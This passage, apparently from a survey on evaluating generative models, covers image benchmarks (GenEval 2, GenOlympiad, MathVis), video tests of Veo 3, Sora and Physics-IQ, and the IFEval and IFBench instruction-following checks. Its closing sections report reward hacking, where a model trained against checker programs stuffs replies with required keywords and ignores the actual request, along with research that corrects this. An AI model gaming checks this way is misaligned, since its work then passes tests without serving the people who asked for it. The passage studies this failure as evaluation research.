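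The 83.7% is the share of GenEval's rejections that were judged false. Mun and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of correct images that GenEval rejects, which is much lower. EPIC scored 90% on GenEval, so 227 failures imply a little over 2,000 images, and 190 false rejections would be roughly 9% of the correct ones. Another model judged the rejected images, and the researchers audited only their own system's failures. They had some reason to look for errors in the checker, because a simpler method, which generates 32 images and keeps the one a scoring model scores highest, had beaten EPIC on GenEval by 96.4% to 90.0%. But human judgments of Gemini's images led to much the same conclusion.

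When a language model first added detail to the prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, so the test had little left to measure.

### GenEval 2 and two ways of averaging

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts, grouped by how many requirements, or "atoms", they contain. Each object, attribute, count or relation is one atom, so "three pink pigs" has three and "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin" has ten. There are 100 prompts at each level from three atoms to ten. Counts now go up to seven, and some prompts describe one animal doing something to another, such as chasing it.

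Human annotators checked each requirement, or atom, separately on half of the benchmark. The best atom-level score was 85.3%, but no model met every requirement in more than 35.8% of prompts. If a model met each atom 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 62% of the three-atom prompts and 20% of the ten-atom prompts, averaging 38% over the whole range. Error rates on single requirements are therefore nearly enough to explain the low strict score, without a special explanation such as models becoming confused by long prompts.

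The automatic checker, Soft-TIFA, returns to the question method. A vision model receives one question per atom, and the checker records the probability that it assigns to the correct answer. There are then two ways to combine the probabilities for a prompt with n atoms:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_n}{n}, \qquad \text{GM} = (p_1 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}.$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) gives partial credit when an image meets only some of the requirements. The geometric mean (GM) drops sharply when any one probability is close to zero, and researchers use it to estimate the share of prompts that a model gets entirely right. Suppose an image meets nine of ten requirements, and the vision model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of those nine and 0.01 to the tenth. The AM is 0.89 and the GM is 0.63, whereas a score that required all ten would be zero. If the vision model instead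 assigned the tenth a probability of one in a million, the GM would fall to 0.25 for the same image. The GM is therefore stricter than the AM, but it still gives partial credit, and it depends on the vision model's confidence as well as on the image.

For real models the choice matters a great deal. Mun and colleagues scored one set of images by FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a small open-weight model, both ways and got an AM of 79.06% and a GM of 34.16%. It did well on objects (96%) and attributes (89%), and poorly on counts (58%) and on actions between two animals (38%). The GM also fell steeply as requirements were added:

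| Atoms in the prompt | One image | With EPIC's checks and retries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 89% |
| 5 | 39% | 79% |
| 7 | 23% | 71% |
| 10 | 17% | 48% |

The right-hand column shows how much an image model can gain from a checker that identifies the broken requirement. EPIC turns the prompt into a fixed list of checks and runs them on each image. If a check fails, it either edits the faulty part or starts again. It averaged 13.6 runs of the image model per prompt and reached a GM of 71.46%, compared with 41.60% for generating 32 images and picking one by an overall score.

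EPIC's own checks often reject requirements that the image meets. In an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, 92% of the requirements the checks passed were met, but the checks passed only 62% of all the requirements that were met. This is tolerable in a retry loop, because a false reject only leads to another attempt, while a false accept ends the search with a wrong picture. EPIC's gain may also apply to fewer kinds of prompts than its GenEval 2 results suggest. On 600 prompts in ordinary language, it had no statistically significant advantage over a single image.

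All these scores are also noisy, because most evaluators generate few images per prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates the noise in a GM score from one image per prompt at about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt halves the noise. A two-point lead based on one image per prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is better.

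### GenOlympiad and the 23 dice

Adding more objects to a prompt is one way to make a test harder. Hu and colleagues instead looked for single requirements that are hard to meet and easy to verify. They wrote 801 prompts with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and sorted them into nine axes:

- quantity and precision, such as 35 objects or an exact angle
- latent computation, where the model has to work out something the prompt doesn't state
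- physical consistency, such as where water jets from different heights land
- spatial and 3D reasoning, such as three-point perspective
- text fidelity, such as 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation"
- symbolic systems, such as circuits, molecules and sheet music
- long-range consistency, such as a character's clothes across the panels of a comic
- counterfactual instructions, such as a losing football team that celebrates its loss
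- world knowledge, such as national flags

One latent-computation prompt requires 23 dice that sum to 131. The highest possible total is 138 and a random throw averages about 80, so an ordinary-looking scatter of dice will almost never add up to 131. The model has to find a set of faces that works, such as sixteen sixes and seven fives, and then draw it with exactly 23 dice.

The checker for this prompt works in stages:

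1. A vision model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. A single "no" gives the image zero.
2. The program draws a box around each die, and the vision model confirms whether the boxes are right. If they aren't, the program tries again, up to a limit.
3. The program saves the position and size of every box in a file, with the number shown on each die.
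4. A short script counts the dice and adds up the numbers.

To check whether a compass needle points at the setting sun, the program extends the needle with a line, outlines the sun, and calculates whether the two meet. In both cases the vision model makes only simple local judgements, and the program does the rest with ordinary arithmetic. Each image is judged on an average of 2.2 hard questions. The strict score requires an image to pass all of them, while the relaxed score gives weighted partial credit. A picture with 23 dice that sum to 130 would get zero on the strict score and partial credit on the relaxed one.

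Hu and colleagues compared the checker's answers with human answers on 117 questions that needed the boxes and lines. Adding them raised the vision model's agreement with people from 68.4%, when it answered from the picture alone, to 91.5%. Over a wider set of 365 questions, agreement was 95.3%, with 4 false accepts and 13 false rejects.

Those 13 came from 187 questions on which people had passed the image, a false reject rate of 7% per question. If an image is judged on four questions and the errors are independent, a fully correct image has about a 25% chance of failing at least one. The strict scores are therefore probably too low for the images that the checker scored.

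### Drawing with pixels and drawing with code

Google's Nano Banana Pro had the best result among ordinary image generators, but two other approaches did better. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 drew the image. In the other, GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page whose code drew the image.

| | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra, by code |
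|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |
| Relaxed score | 40.0 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict, latent computation | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Strict, text fidelity | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Strict, quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Strict, spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |

Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score. On latent computation, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, almost level with Astra's code, probably because the language model did the computation. Once a prompt spells out which face each die should show, the image model only has to draw it. This suggests that its original failures on this axis were mostly failures to work out what to draw. Rewriting didn't help on spatial reasoning, where the difficulty lies in the drawing. A specialised rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B,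 left the overall strict score almost unchanged at 15.1, so longer prompts aren't enough by themselves.

Code also has an advantage on quantities. A program can repeat a drawing instruction exactly 35 times, whereas an image generator has no counting step and has to produce all 35 objects along with the rest of the picture. A program can also print text character by character. The remaining errors come from working out the scene, and Astra still failed on more than half of the tasks. The coding models also had internet access, which may have helped with questions about the real world.

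GPT-4.1 rated the pictures' looks from 0 to 10, and Astra's averaged 4.61, lower than GPT-Image-2.5's 5.51 and Nano Banana Pro's 5.08. Astra still nearly matched ByteDance's image generator Seedream 5.0 Pro, which got 4.62. Better accuracy doesn't always come with worse looks, since the original Nano Banana did poorly on both, with 2.99 for looks and a strict score of 5.5. Someone who wants a photograph may have no use for a computer drawing, even one with the right number of dice, but the benchmark only counts this if one of its questions covers it.

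Strict and relaxed scoring rank the models in mostly the same order. One exception is Seedream 5.0 Pro, which scores slightly higher than GPT-Image-2.5 under strict scoring (15.1 against 14.9) but slightly lower under relaxed scoring (28.4 against 29.6). Both gaps are too small to mean much. In a second run of the whole benchmark, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score was 14.2.

### Withheld tasks and prompts chosen to be hard

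When the program can't place its boxes or lines reliably, Hu and colleagues leave the task out of that model's score. This makes sense when correct objects hide one another. But the program can also fail because of illegible text or the wrong objects, which are errors in the image itself.

The withheld share is higher for weaker models. Its rank correlation with the strict score is −0.92, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Withholding therefore probably inflates the weak models' scores. For example, if a model has 40 of 100 tasks withheld and passes 6 of the other 60, its strict score is 10%, but it would be 6% if all the withheld images were bad and counted as failures. Models are also scored on different sets of tasks, so a table that counted withheld images as failures would be useful.

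The researchers filtered the prompts for difficulty by having five image models try each candidate task. They dropped a task if three or more models got full marks or if the average score was too high. Hu and colleagues say that a strict score of 23.9 therefore does not estimate how often Nano Banana Pro fails on ordinary requests. Still, the fixed list gives a rate, which Marcus's hand-picked failures do not, and anyone can run the next model on it.

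The filter may also distort comparisons between models. It removed tasks on which the five models did well, and they had presumably passed some of those by luck or because of a particular strength. Hu and colleagues generated new images for the final scores and used models from several families to limit the bias, but they accept that it may remain. GPT-Image-2.5, which wasn't one of the five, scored 14.9, compared with 10.2 for GPT-Image-2, which was. Some of that improvement could come from the filter.

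On "arena" sites, people see two images for the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. Hu and colleagues find a strong correlation between the relaxed score and the ratings on three such sites. This is not very surprising, because the comparison covers everything from small open-weight models to the best commercial ones, and the better models tend to be better at everything. Among the leading models, the two rankings can still differ, since voters comparing two attractive pictures of dice are unlikely to check the total. Nano Banana Pro, for example, is far ahead of the other image generators on GenOlympiad but only in the middle of the arena rankings.

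The second run of GPT-Image-2.5 also shows that an average can hide changes in individual tasks. Its strict score changed by less than a point, and 702 tasks got the same score both times. But up to 99 tasks got a different score, which is a lot for a model that fully passes no more than about 120 tasks in a run.

### The same figure three times

*MathVis* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports three attempts by every model at each of 512 mathematical figures, from fields such as complex analysis and differential geometry. The models write each figure as TikZ or SVG code, without tools or internet access.

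Most mathematical statements don't determine a picture. The researchers started from 8,114 candidates and discarded 5,345 of them because several different drawings would have been equally legitimate, with no accepted standard to choose between them. For each figure they kept, experts wrote a list of requirements. A figure passes only if it clears three hurdles:

- The code is in the right format, it runs, and the picture isn't empty. This is the technical gate.
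- Every mathematical requirement is met.
- Every requirement on legibility and layout is met in full.

One task illustrates Rouché's theorem, which says that adding one function to another doesn't change the number of zeros inside a closed curve if the added function is smaller everywhere on the curve. The prompt gives the two functions, z³ and z + 1, and the curve, a circle of radius 2. The figure has to meet five mathematical requirements: identify the circle, draw and label the curves that z³ and z³ + z + 1 map it to, give the inequality that makes the theorem apply, indicate that there are three zeros, and state the conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure failed three of these requirements, and the figure from Claude Fable 5, working as an agent with tools, failed two.

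One of Fable's two failures was not stating the conclusion. The prompt asks only for a figure "to illustrate the application" of the theorem, and the models aren't given the list of requirements. A mathematician might well expect such a figure to include the conclusion, but some MathVis failures may reflect disagreement about what the prompt asked for. Wei and colleagues describe a procedure for measuring agreement between expert reviewers but don't report the results.

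Astra had the best scores. Its files passed the technical gate 94.4% of the time, but its pass@1 was 31.25%, so around 60% of its attempts rendered properly but were wrong. Few of those failures were about layout alone, since an average that gives partial credit for legibility is only half a point above the strict rate.

Over three attempts, Astra's pass@3 was 38.28% and its pass^3 was 24.22%. If every task had the same 31.25% chance of success on each attempt, pass^3 would be 0.3125 cubed, or about 3%. The measured value is eight times as high. The published rates are enough to work out how many tasks Astra passed never, once, twice and three times:

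| Attempts passed, out of three | Tasks, as measured | Tasks, if all had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 166 |
| 1 | 44 | 227 |
| 2 | 28 | 103 |
| 3 | 124 | 16 |

Only 72 of the 512 tasks landed in the two middle rows, where most would have landed if Astra had been equally likely to pass every task. Luck decides few cases, because Astra either can or can't draw most of the figures. When it passed a task on one attempt, it passed on another attempt about 85% of the time, compared with about 7% when it had failed one.

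Retrying helps little here, even with a perfect checker, because two extra attempts raise the share of solved tasks by only seven points. The other models score lower but follow the same pattern. Fable 5 had a pass@1 of 26.56%, a pass@3 of 29.30% and a pass^3 of 19.14%.

MathVis reports both a pass@1, based on a single attempt per task, and an average over all three attempts. The pass@1 is higher for all 16 model configurations, by between half a point and about two points. If the order of the attempts made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 65,536. The attempts used for pass@1 probably differed from the others in some way, so the three-attempt average of 30.73% is the safer estimate of Astra's per-trial success rate.

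## Video models: selected clips and success rates

A video generator has to get both the contents of each frame and the order of events right. Most people first see such a model's output in a clip that its maker or an artist chose to publish, and they can't tell from that clip how many others failed.

### The making of "Air Head"

In March 2024, OpenAI's *Sora* (2024) presented "Air Head", a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Shy Kids, a Toronto production company, made it with Sora, OpenAI's first video generator, which the public couldn't use yet. DW's *'Air Head'* described the film as indistinguishable from live action at first glance.

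Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, explained the process in an interview for fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). For about a minute and a half of film, he estimated that the team made hundreds of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each. He also guessed that they generated 300 times as much footage as they used. The two estimates don't quite fit together, because 300 times 90 seconds is 7.5 hours, or 1,350 clips even if every clip ran for 20 seconds. (Cederberg did warn that his maths was bad.)

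Shy Kids worked as if they were editing a documentary, gathering a lot of footage and adapting the story to it. They could discard a clip that matched its prompt or keep one that didn't, so the ratio doesn't measure how often Sora failed. The closest figure to a success rate in the interview is Cederberg's guess that Sora produced a requested camera pan six times out of ten.

The team also corrected the clips they kept. Sora sometimes made the balloon the wrong colour, drew a face on it or hung a string down the man's shirt, so they recoloured balloons and painted out faces. They sped up the many clips that came out in slow motion. Sora didn't produce a shot tilting up from the man's jeans to his head, because it always kept the balloon in view, so the team generated a tall picture and moved a crop up it. Then they sharpened everything with other software, adjusted the colours and added film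 grain.

Futurism complained that the film had needed more human work than OpenAI first suggested. OpenAI did mention on its page that the artists had edited their videos and were free to modify Sora's footage, but not how much they had changed. The film is good evidence of what three people could make with Sora in about two weeks, but not of what Sora would produce from a given prompt.

### Twelve videos per task

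In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Google's video model, Veo 3, and published its success rates, including low ones. They argue that Veo 3 can do a wide range of visual tasks "zero-shot", meaning that it is given an instruction but no training or worked examples for the task. They also argue that video models may become general-purpose tools for vision, as language models did for text.

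Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction for each of 62 tasks, generated 12 eight-second videos per task (744 in total), and judged themselves how many solved it. Seven larger experiments comparing Veo 3 with Veo 2, mostly scored automatically, added another 17,640 videos. A language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it, so some solutions may have come from the language model, as the researchers suspect happened with Sudoku. For mazes, robot navigation and symmetry puzzles, they checked that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the answer from the picture alone.

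In their interpretation, any success rate above zero "suggests that the model possesses the ability to solve the task", and a rate close to 1 means that the model solves it reliably, whatever random choices it makes.

In one task, Veo 3 had to generate a video of numbered bubbles popping in numerical order. It succeeded in 1 of 12 videos, a rate of 0.08. When the task was to sharpen a blurred photograph, all 12 videos succeeded. At 95% confidence, one success in 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.4% or as high as 34%, and 12 successes in 12 are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 22%.

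The rate can also depend heavily on what counts as success. In one task, a person has to get a walnut out of an aquarium. Wiedemer and colleagues report that Veo 3 showed the person retrieving it with a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but only one of those videos showed this without anything passing through the glass. The prompt didn't mention that glass is solid, though any viewer would expect it to be. In another task, the prompt asks for a hand to remove every item in a picture, but they counted a video as a success if the hand removed at least three.

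### Best frame and last frame

Some tasks call for a still picture, such as a photograph with each object covered in a flat colour. The evaluator then has to choose which frame of the video to treat as the answer, and an eight-second video at 24 frames per second has 192 frames.

Wiedemer and colleagues score these tasks in two ways. Last-frame scoring always uses the final frame, so the choice of frame is fixed in advance. It can underrate Veo 3, which tends to keep the scene moving after completing the task. Best-frame scoring compares every frame with the correct answer and keeps the highest score. This gives an upper bound on performance, and only someone who already has the correct answer can use it.

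On the object-colouring task, Veo 3's best frame in ten attempts had an average overlap with the correct outlines of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Wiedemer and colleagues label this result pass@10, but it is the best score in ten attempts rather than a chance of success. They call it comparable to the 0.73 of Google's image model Nano Banana. The comparison favours Veo 3, because an image model produces only one picture per attempt. Veo 3's ten attempts at each picture give about 1,920 frames to choose from, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

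Their maze test is stricter, because a program follows a red circle through the whole video and fails any attempt in which the circle crosses a wall or the goal moves. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 had a pass@10 of 78%, compared with 14% for Veo 2. A program that checked only the last frame would have accepted a circle that jumped over the walls. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) uses the term "outcome-hacking" for videos in which the final picture is right but the steps leading to it are wrong. *Apple-π* (2026), a physics benchmark, deals with both problems. For most tasks, it prompts the model to end on its answer and scores the last frame, but it scores the whole video when the model has to show how a scene unfolds.

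### What one success in twelve is worth

The case for the greater-than-zero rule starts from the idea that a model can have an ability without showing it on a particular prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to complete symmetrical patterns, wording the instruction ten different ways. Depending on the wording, it solved between 8% and 48% of patterns based on familiar shapes, and between 4% and 68% of random ones. A low score may therefore reflect a poor prompt, and the researchers treat their results as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do.

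They also expect occasional successes to become frequent ones. GPT-3, an early language model, did worse than specialised systems on many tasks, and later training made its successors far more dependable. Training on a checker's verdicts works by rewarding successes, so it can start from a model that succeeds once in 12 attempts but not from one that never succeeds. The office-task training described earlier made a language model succeed more often on tasks it could already do sometimes. *Wan-R1* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a video model, using mazes and box-pushing puzzles.

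Another of their arguments, that pass@10 is consistently higher than pass@1, is weaker because this is true of any system that succeeds only some of the time. They also saw no sign of the gains levelling off by the tenth attempt, which is more informative.

One objection to the rule is that a model can succeed by luck. In one of the larger experiments, Veo 3 had to line up the animals from a photograph against a white background, and a program counted them in the last frame. There were between one and nine animals, so a guess would be right one time in nine, and at least one of ten guesses would be right 69% of the time. Veo 3 reached 93%, clearly better than guessing, while Veo 2 was around chance. Wiedemer and colleagues calculated the chance level for this experiment, but the 62 smaller tasks have no such baseline.

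On puzzles with three possible answers, both models did worse than chance when the answer involved a reflection or a rotation. Their success rates were still above zero, so under the rule they would count as having an ability they seem to lack. Taking the most common answer from several attempts lowered their scores on these puzzles, because the models kept making the same mistake.

Errors by the judges matter too, as they did in the image bet. If Veo 3 could never do any of 62 tasks, but the judges wrongly passed 1% of its failed videos, about seven of the tasks would still have at least one video marked as a success.

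The user also has to be able to recognise the occasional success. Anyone can see which video pops the bubbles in the right order, but a user who wants the outlines of objects in a photograph can't pick the best frame by its score, because calculating the score requires the correct outlines.

So the rule is reasonable for tasks, such as the mazes, that a model rarely solves by luck and that the evaluator checks in full. It is much less convincing when guesses often succeed or the evaluator misses a requirement.

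### An independent test of Veo 3

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim a month later. Five experts chose problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and medical images. Veo 3 made six videos for each prompt. The researchers rated its performance on each problem as good, moderate or bad, and recorded the share of videos that succeeded. They relaxed their standards for camera movement because most video models couldn't reliably hold the camera still.

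Veo 3 did well at focusing on a clearly visible object but failed when the object was tiny. It traced a short path with few branches in some but not all attempts, and it almost always failed on a long route with many branches. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as zero-shot reasoners on their own but could be useful alongside models built for reasoning.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Guo and colleagues also take a success rate above zero as a sign of some potential, but they ask whether the model is reliable. Their scores of zero don't rule out rare successes, since Veo 3 would fail six times in a row about 59% of the time on a task it solves once in 12 attempts on average.

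Other tests of video reasoning use lenient measures. *V-ReasonBench* (2025) ran six commercial models five times per prompt and used pass@5 as its main score, which counts a prompt as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. *Thinking with Video* (2025), which favours the idea of video reasoning, gave OpenAI's Sora 2 puzzles about coloured grids and counted correct pixels, because completely correct grids are hard to produce.

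*RULER-Bench* (2025) investigated the cause of the failures by having a language model write the expected outcome into each prompt. This substantially improved the results from Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, as rewritten prompts had done for images of dice. Both models still struggled to produce videos that followed the rules, so working out the answer was only part of the difficulty.

### Physics-IQ: realism and physical accuracy

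The walnut that passes through glass violates the laws of physics, which most prompts require only implicitly. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow these laws by comparing generated video with real film. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles, for a total of 396 videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame from the end of those three seconds, usually with a description of the scene, and generates the next five seconds.

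A program compares the generated video with what really happened, using four measures:

- where movement occurs
- where and when it occurs
- where and how much movement occurs
- how much the pixels differ

The first three measure overlap, the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where either does. Even two takes of the same real experiment overlap by an average of 0.68 on the first measure. Motamed and colleagues therefore scale the combined Physics-IQ score so that a second real take would get 100. The best of the eight model versions they tested, Google's VideoPoet working from several frames, got 29.5. This is a partial score, not the percentage of experiments it got right. The comparison can penalise a continuation that is physically possible but differs from the filmed one.

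A separate test measured realism by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asking it to pick the generated one. It was right 86.9% of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere but only 55.6% of the time for Sora, when guessing would give 50%. Sora's videos were therefore the most realistic by this test, yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0. In another model's video, every frame looks convincing, but when someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

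Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between how realistic videos looked and how well they followed physics. But with only eight data points, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.71 to count as significant, so the two could still be related. The results show that a video can look realistic and still be physically wrong.

Sora also scored low because it often cut to a new shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera. The program counted these cuts as movement in the wrong place, even though a cut doesn't break any physical law. Motamed and colleagues expected Sora's score to improve substantially if a later version obeyed the camera instruction.

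### Where models stood in 2026

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found faults in many of its 198 test videos. The prompts for 69 were unclear. One described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but gave no hint of its speed, so a model couldn't know whether the ball would reach the duck. In 59 videos, the program was picking up movement that had nothing to do with the physical effect under test. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and changed the formula so that every video counts equally. They then tested six models, each working from a single image:

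| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The formulas differ, so the rankings are easier to compare than the scores. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. With the new formula and the cleaned videos, better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement.

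Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run with the old prompts in October 2025, but only 15.7 in April 2026 on the same formula and videos. Repeated runs in April differed by only about a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The service offered as Sora 2 may have changed, so published scores for commercial models should include the test date.

Some larger models score higher on the original benchmark. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super scores 43.8 when it starts from one image and 59.7 when it starts from three seconds of video, compared with best results of 22.8 and 29.5 in the 2025 study. Generating several continuations and using a separate scoring model to choose among them raised the Cosmos scores to 48.9 and 63.4. A user could do this too because, unlike best-frame scoring, it doesn't require the correct answer. Rädsch and colleagues note that Cosmos 3's official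 single-image entry used prompts refined by a language model, which may have supplied some of the physics.

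## Written instructions that a program can check

Some requirements on text are much easier to check than whether a video breaks the laws of physics, which takes a human viewer or a film of the real event. A program can check "no commas" by searching for the character, "at least 400 words" by splitting the text at spaces and counting the pieces, and "mention the keyword three times" by counting matches. Each check takes a few lines of code and gives the same result every time, regardless of what a reader thinks of the writing.

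Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called IFEval from requirements like these in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They left out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because readers can disagree about whether a reply is funny and have no clear standard for deciding.

### IFEval's four scores

IFEval has 25 types of requirement, called instructions. They cover keywords, length, language, capital letters, punctuation, layout, and how a reply begins or ends. For each of the 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random instructions to an ordinary request. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked every prompt by hand.

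IFEval counts successes in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where the reply follows every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions followed. IFEval also distinguishes between strict and loose checking. The strict check tests the reply exactly as written. The loose check also tests the reply after removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, or any combination of these. An instruction then counts as followed if any of the eight versions, including the original, follows it.

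Suppose a prompt asks for an invitation to a staff picnic that has no commas, contains at least 20 words and ends with the exact phrase "See you there". The model replies with three lines. The first is "Sure, here is an invitation:", the second is an 18-word invitation without commas, and the third is "See you there" in bold, with two asterisks on each side.

| | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|
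| No commas | Fails because of "Sure," | Passes without the first line |
| At least 20 words | Passes with 26 | Passes with 26 |
| Ends with "See you there" | Fails because of the asterisks | Passes without the asterisks |
| Instruction-level accuracy | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Prompt-level accuracy | 0 | 1 |

The loose check is probably adequate for a person who copies out the invitation, since they will skip the first line, but a company whose software emails the reply automatically needs the strict check because the first line would be sent too.

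The loose check can also pass replies that don't follow the instructions. If the prompt had asked for at least 24 words, this reply would still pass, even though no single version of it follows all three instructions. The full reply has 26 words but contains a comma, and the version without the comma has only 21 words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the loose check probably wrongly accepts more replies, so they report it alongside the strict one.

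Their results for two models of the time show how much the choice of score matters:

| | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

The same outputs from PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, can score from 43% to 59% depending on the scoring rules. Partial credit accounts for most of that difference, and the loose reading adds only three or four points.

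Even a simple checking program can pass a wrong response or fail a correct one if its logic doesn't match the wording of the prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found several such mismatches in IFEval.

### New constraints for old skills

By 2025, some models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. They may have learned to follow instructions precisely, or they may have learned only IFEval's 25 types of instruction. Developers had a reason to train on those types, and Nvidia used IFEval's list to make training data for Nemotron-4, according to the model's technical report.

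Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with a benchmark called IFBench. It attaches 58 new types of requirement, which they call constraints, to 300 requests from real chatbot users. For example, a reply may have to contain two statements for every question, put every tenth word in French, or use every standard punctuation mark. People checked that each constraint made sense for its request.

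Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Much stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also scored below 50 on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints, learning those constraints rather than the general skill. The fall in scores doesn't prove this by itself, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, and a model that had never seen either constraint would probably do worse on the ratio. Their training experiments are better evidence, because the experiments control what the model has seen.

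### Training against the checker

Pyatkin and colleagues also used their checking programs to train models. In the main experiments, the model wrote 16 replies to each prompt and learned from the programs' scores. A prompt could carry several constraints, and the rewards for each were added together, so the model could earn partial credit. The training constraints came from IFEval's list and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench.

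This raised the scores of a version of Tülu from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. On IFBench's constraints about words, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. The model had never trained on IFBench's constraints, so it must have learned something that also applied to them.

Other results suggest that much of the learning was specific to the instructions used in training. The researchers trained one model on numbers outside the range used in the test. For example, it might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than one trained on the same range as the test. If it had simply learned to obey a limit, the number should have made little difference. Training on a range that extended beyond the test range worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. In a separate comparison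 of training methods, one run scored 89.65 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench.

The answer seems to lie between the two explanations. Models appear to learn component skills, such as counting or copying, that help with any new constraint that uses them. Pyatkin and colleagues designed their 29 types of training constraint to teach such skills. They also wrote the test constraints, so the gain may be smaller on constraints written by others.

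Small changes in wording also test whether a skill is general. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test that presents each IFEval task in several similar forms and gives credit only if the model succeeds on all of them. Scores fell by up to 61.8% of their original value. The score of GPT-5, the most robust model, fell by 18.3%.

### What the training cost

The reward covered only the constraints, and the answers got worse. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chatbots' answers to general requests, Tülu's score dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only a point or two. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well replies answered the original request, ignoring the constraints, and the replies from before the training scored higher.

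A reply can pass every check in the program and still be useless. One prompt combined a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit with requirements for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of the word "interview" and several other keywords. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never addressed the flower shop.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a second reward. A reply that met at least some of the constraints got a bonus if a separate model rated it a good answer, and lost half a point if not.

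| | Before training | Constraint rewards only | With the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The second reward restored most of the lost quality. The paper describes the resulting model as only slightly worse at following instructions, but the model kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench.

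A later method seems to balance constraints and quality better. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loss of quality in publicly released models. Its method adds a bonus based on how probable the reply is, according to the model before this training, as an answer to the request without its constraints. A thousand repetitions of "interview" would be a very improbable answer to a question about flowers. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method improved IFBench scores while keeping quality near or above its earlier level. The trained models also beat the originals in 40 of 45 comparisons on benchmarks that grade replies against written criteria, so the benefit wasn't limited to the constraints that the programs check.

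### From one requirement to ten

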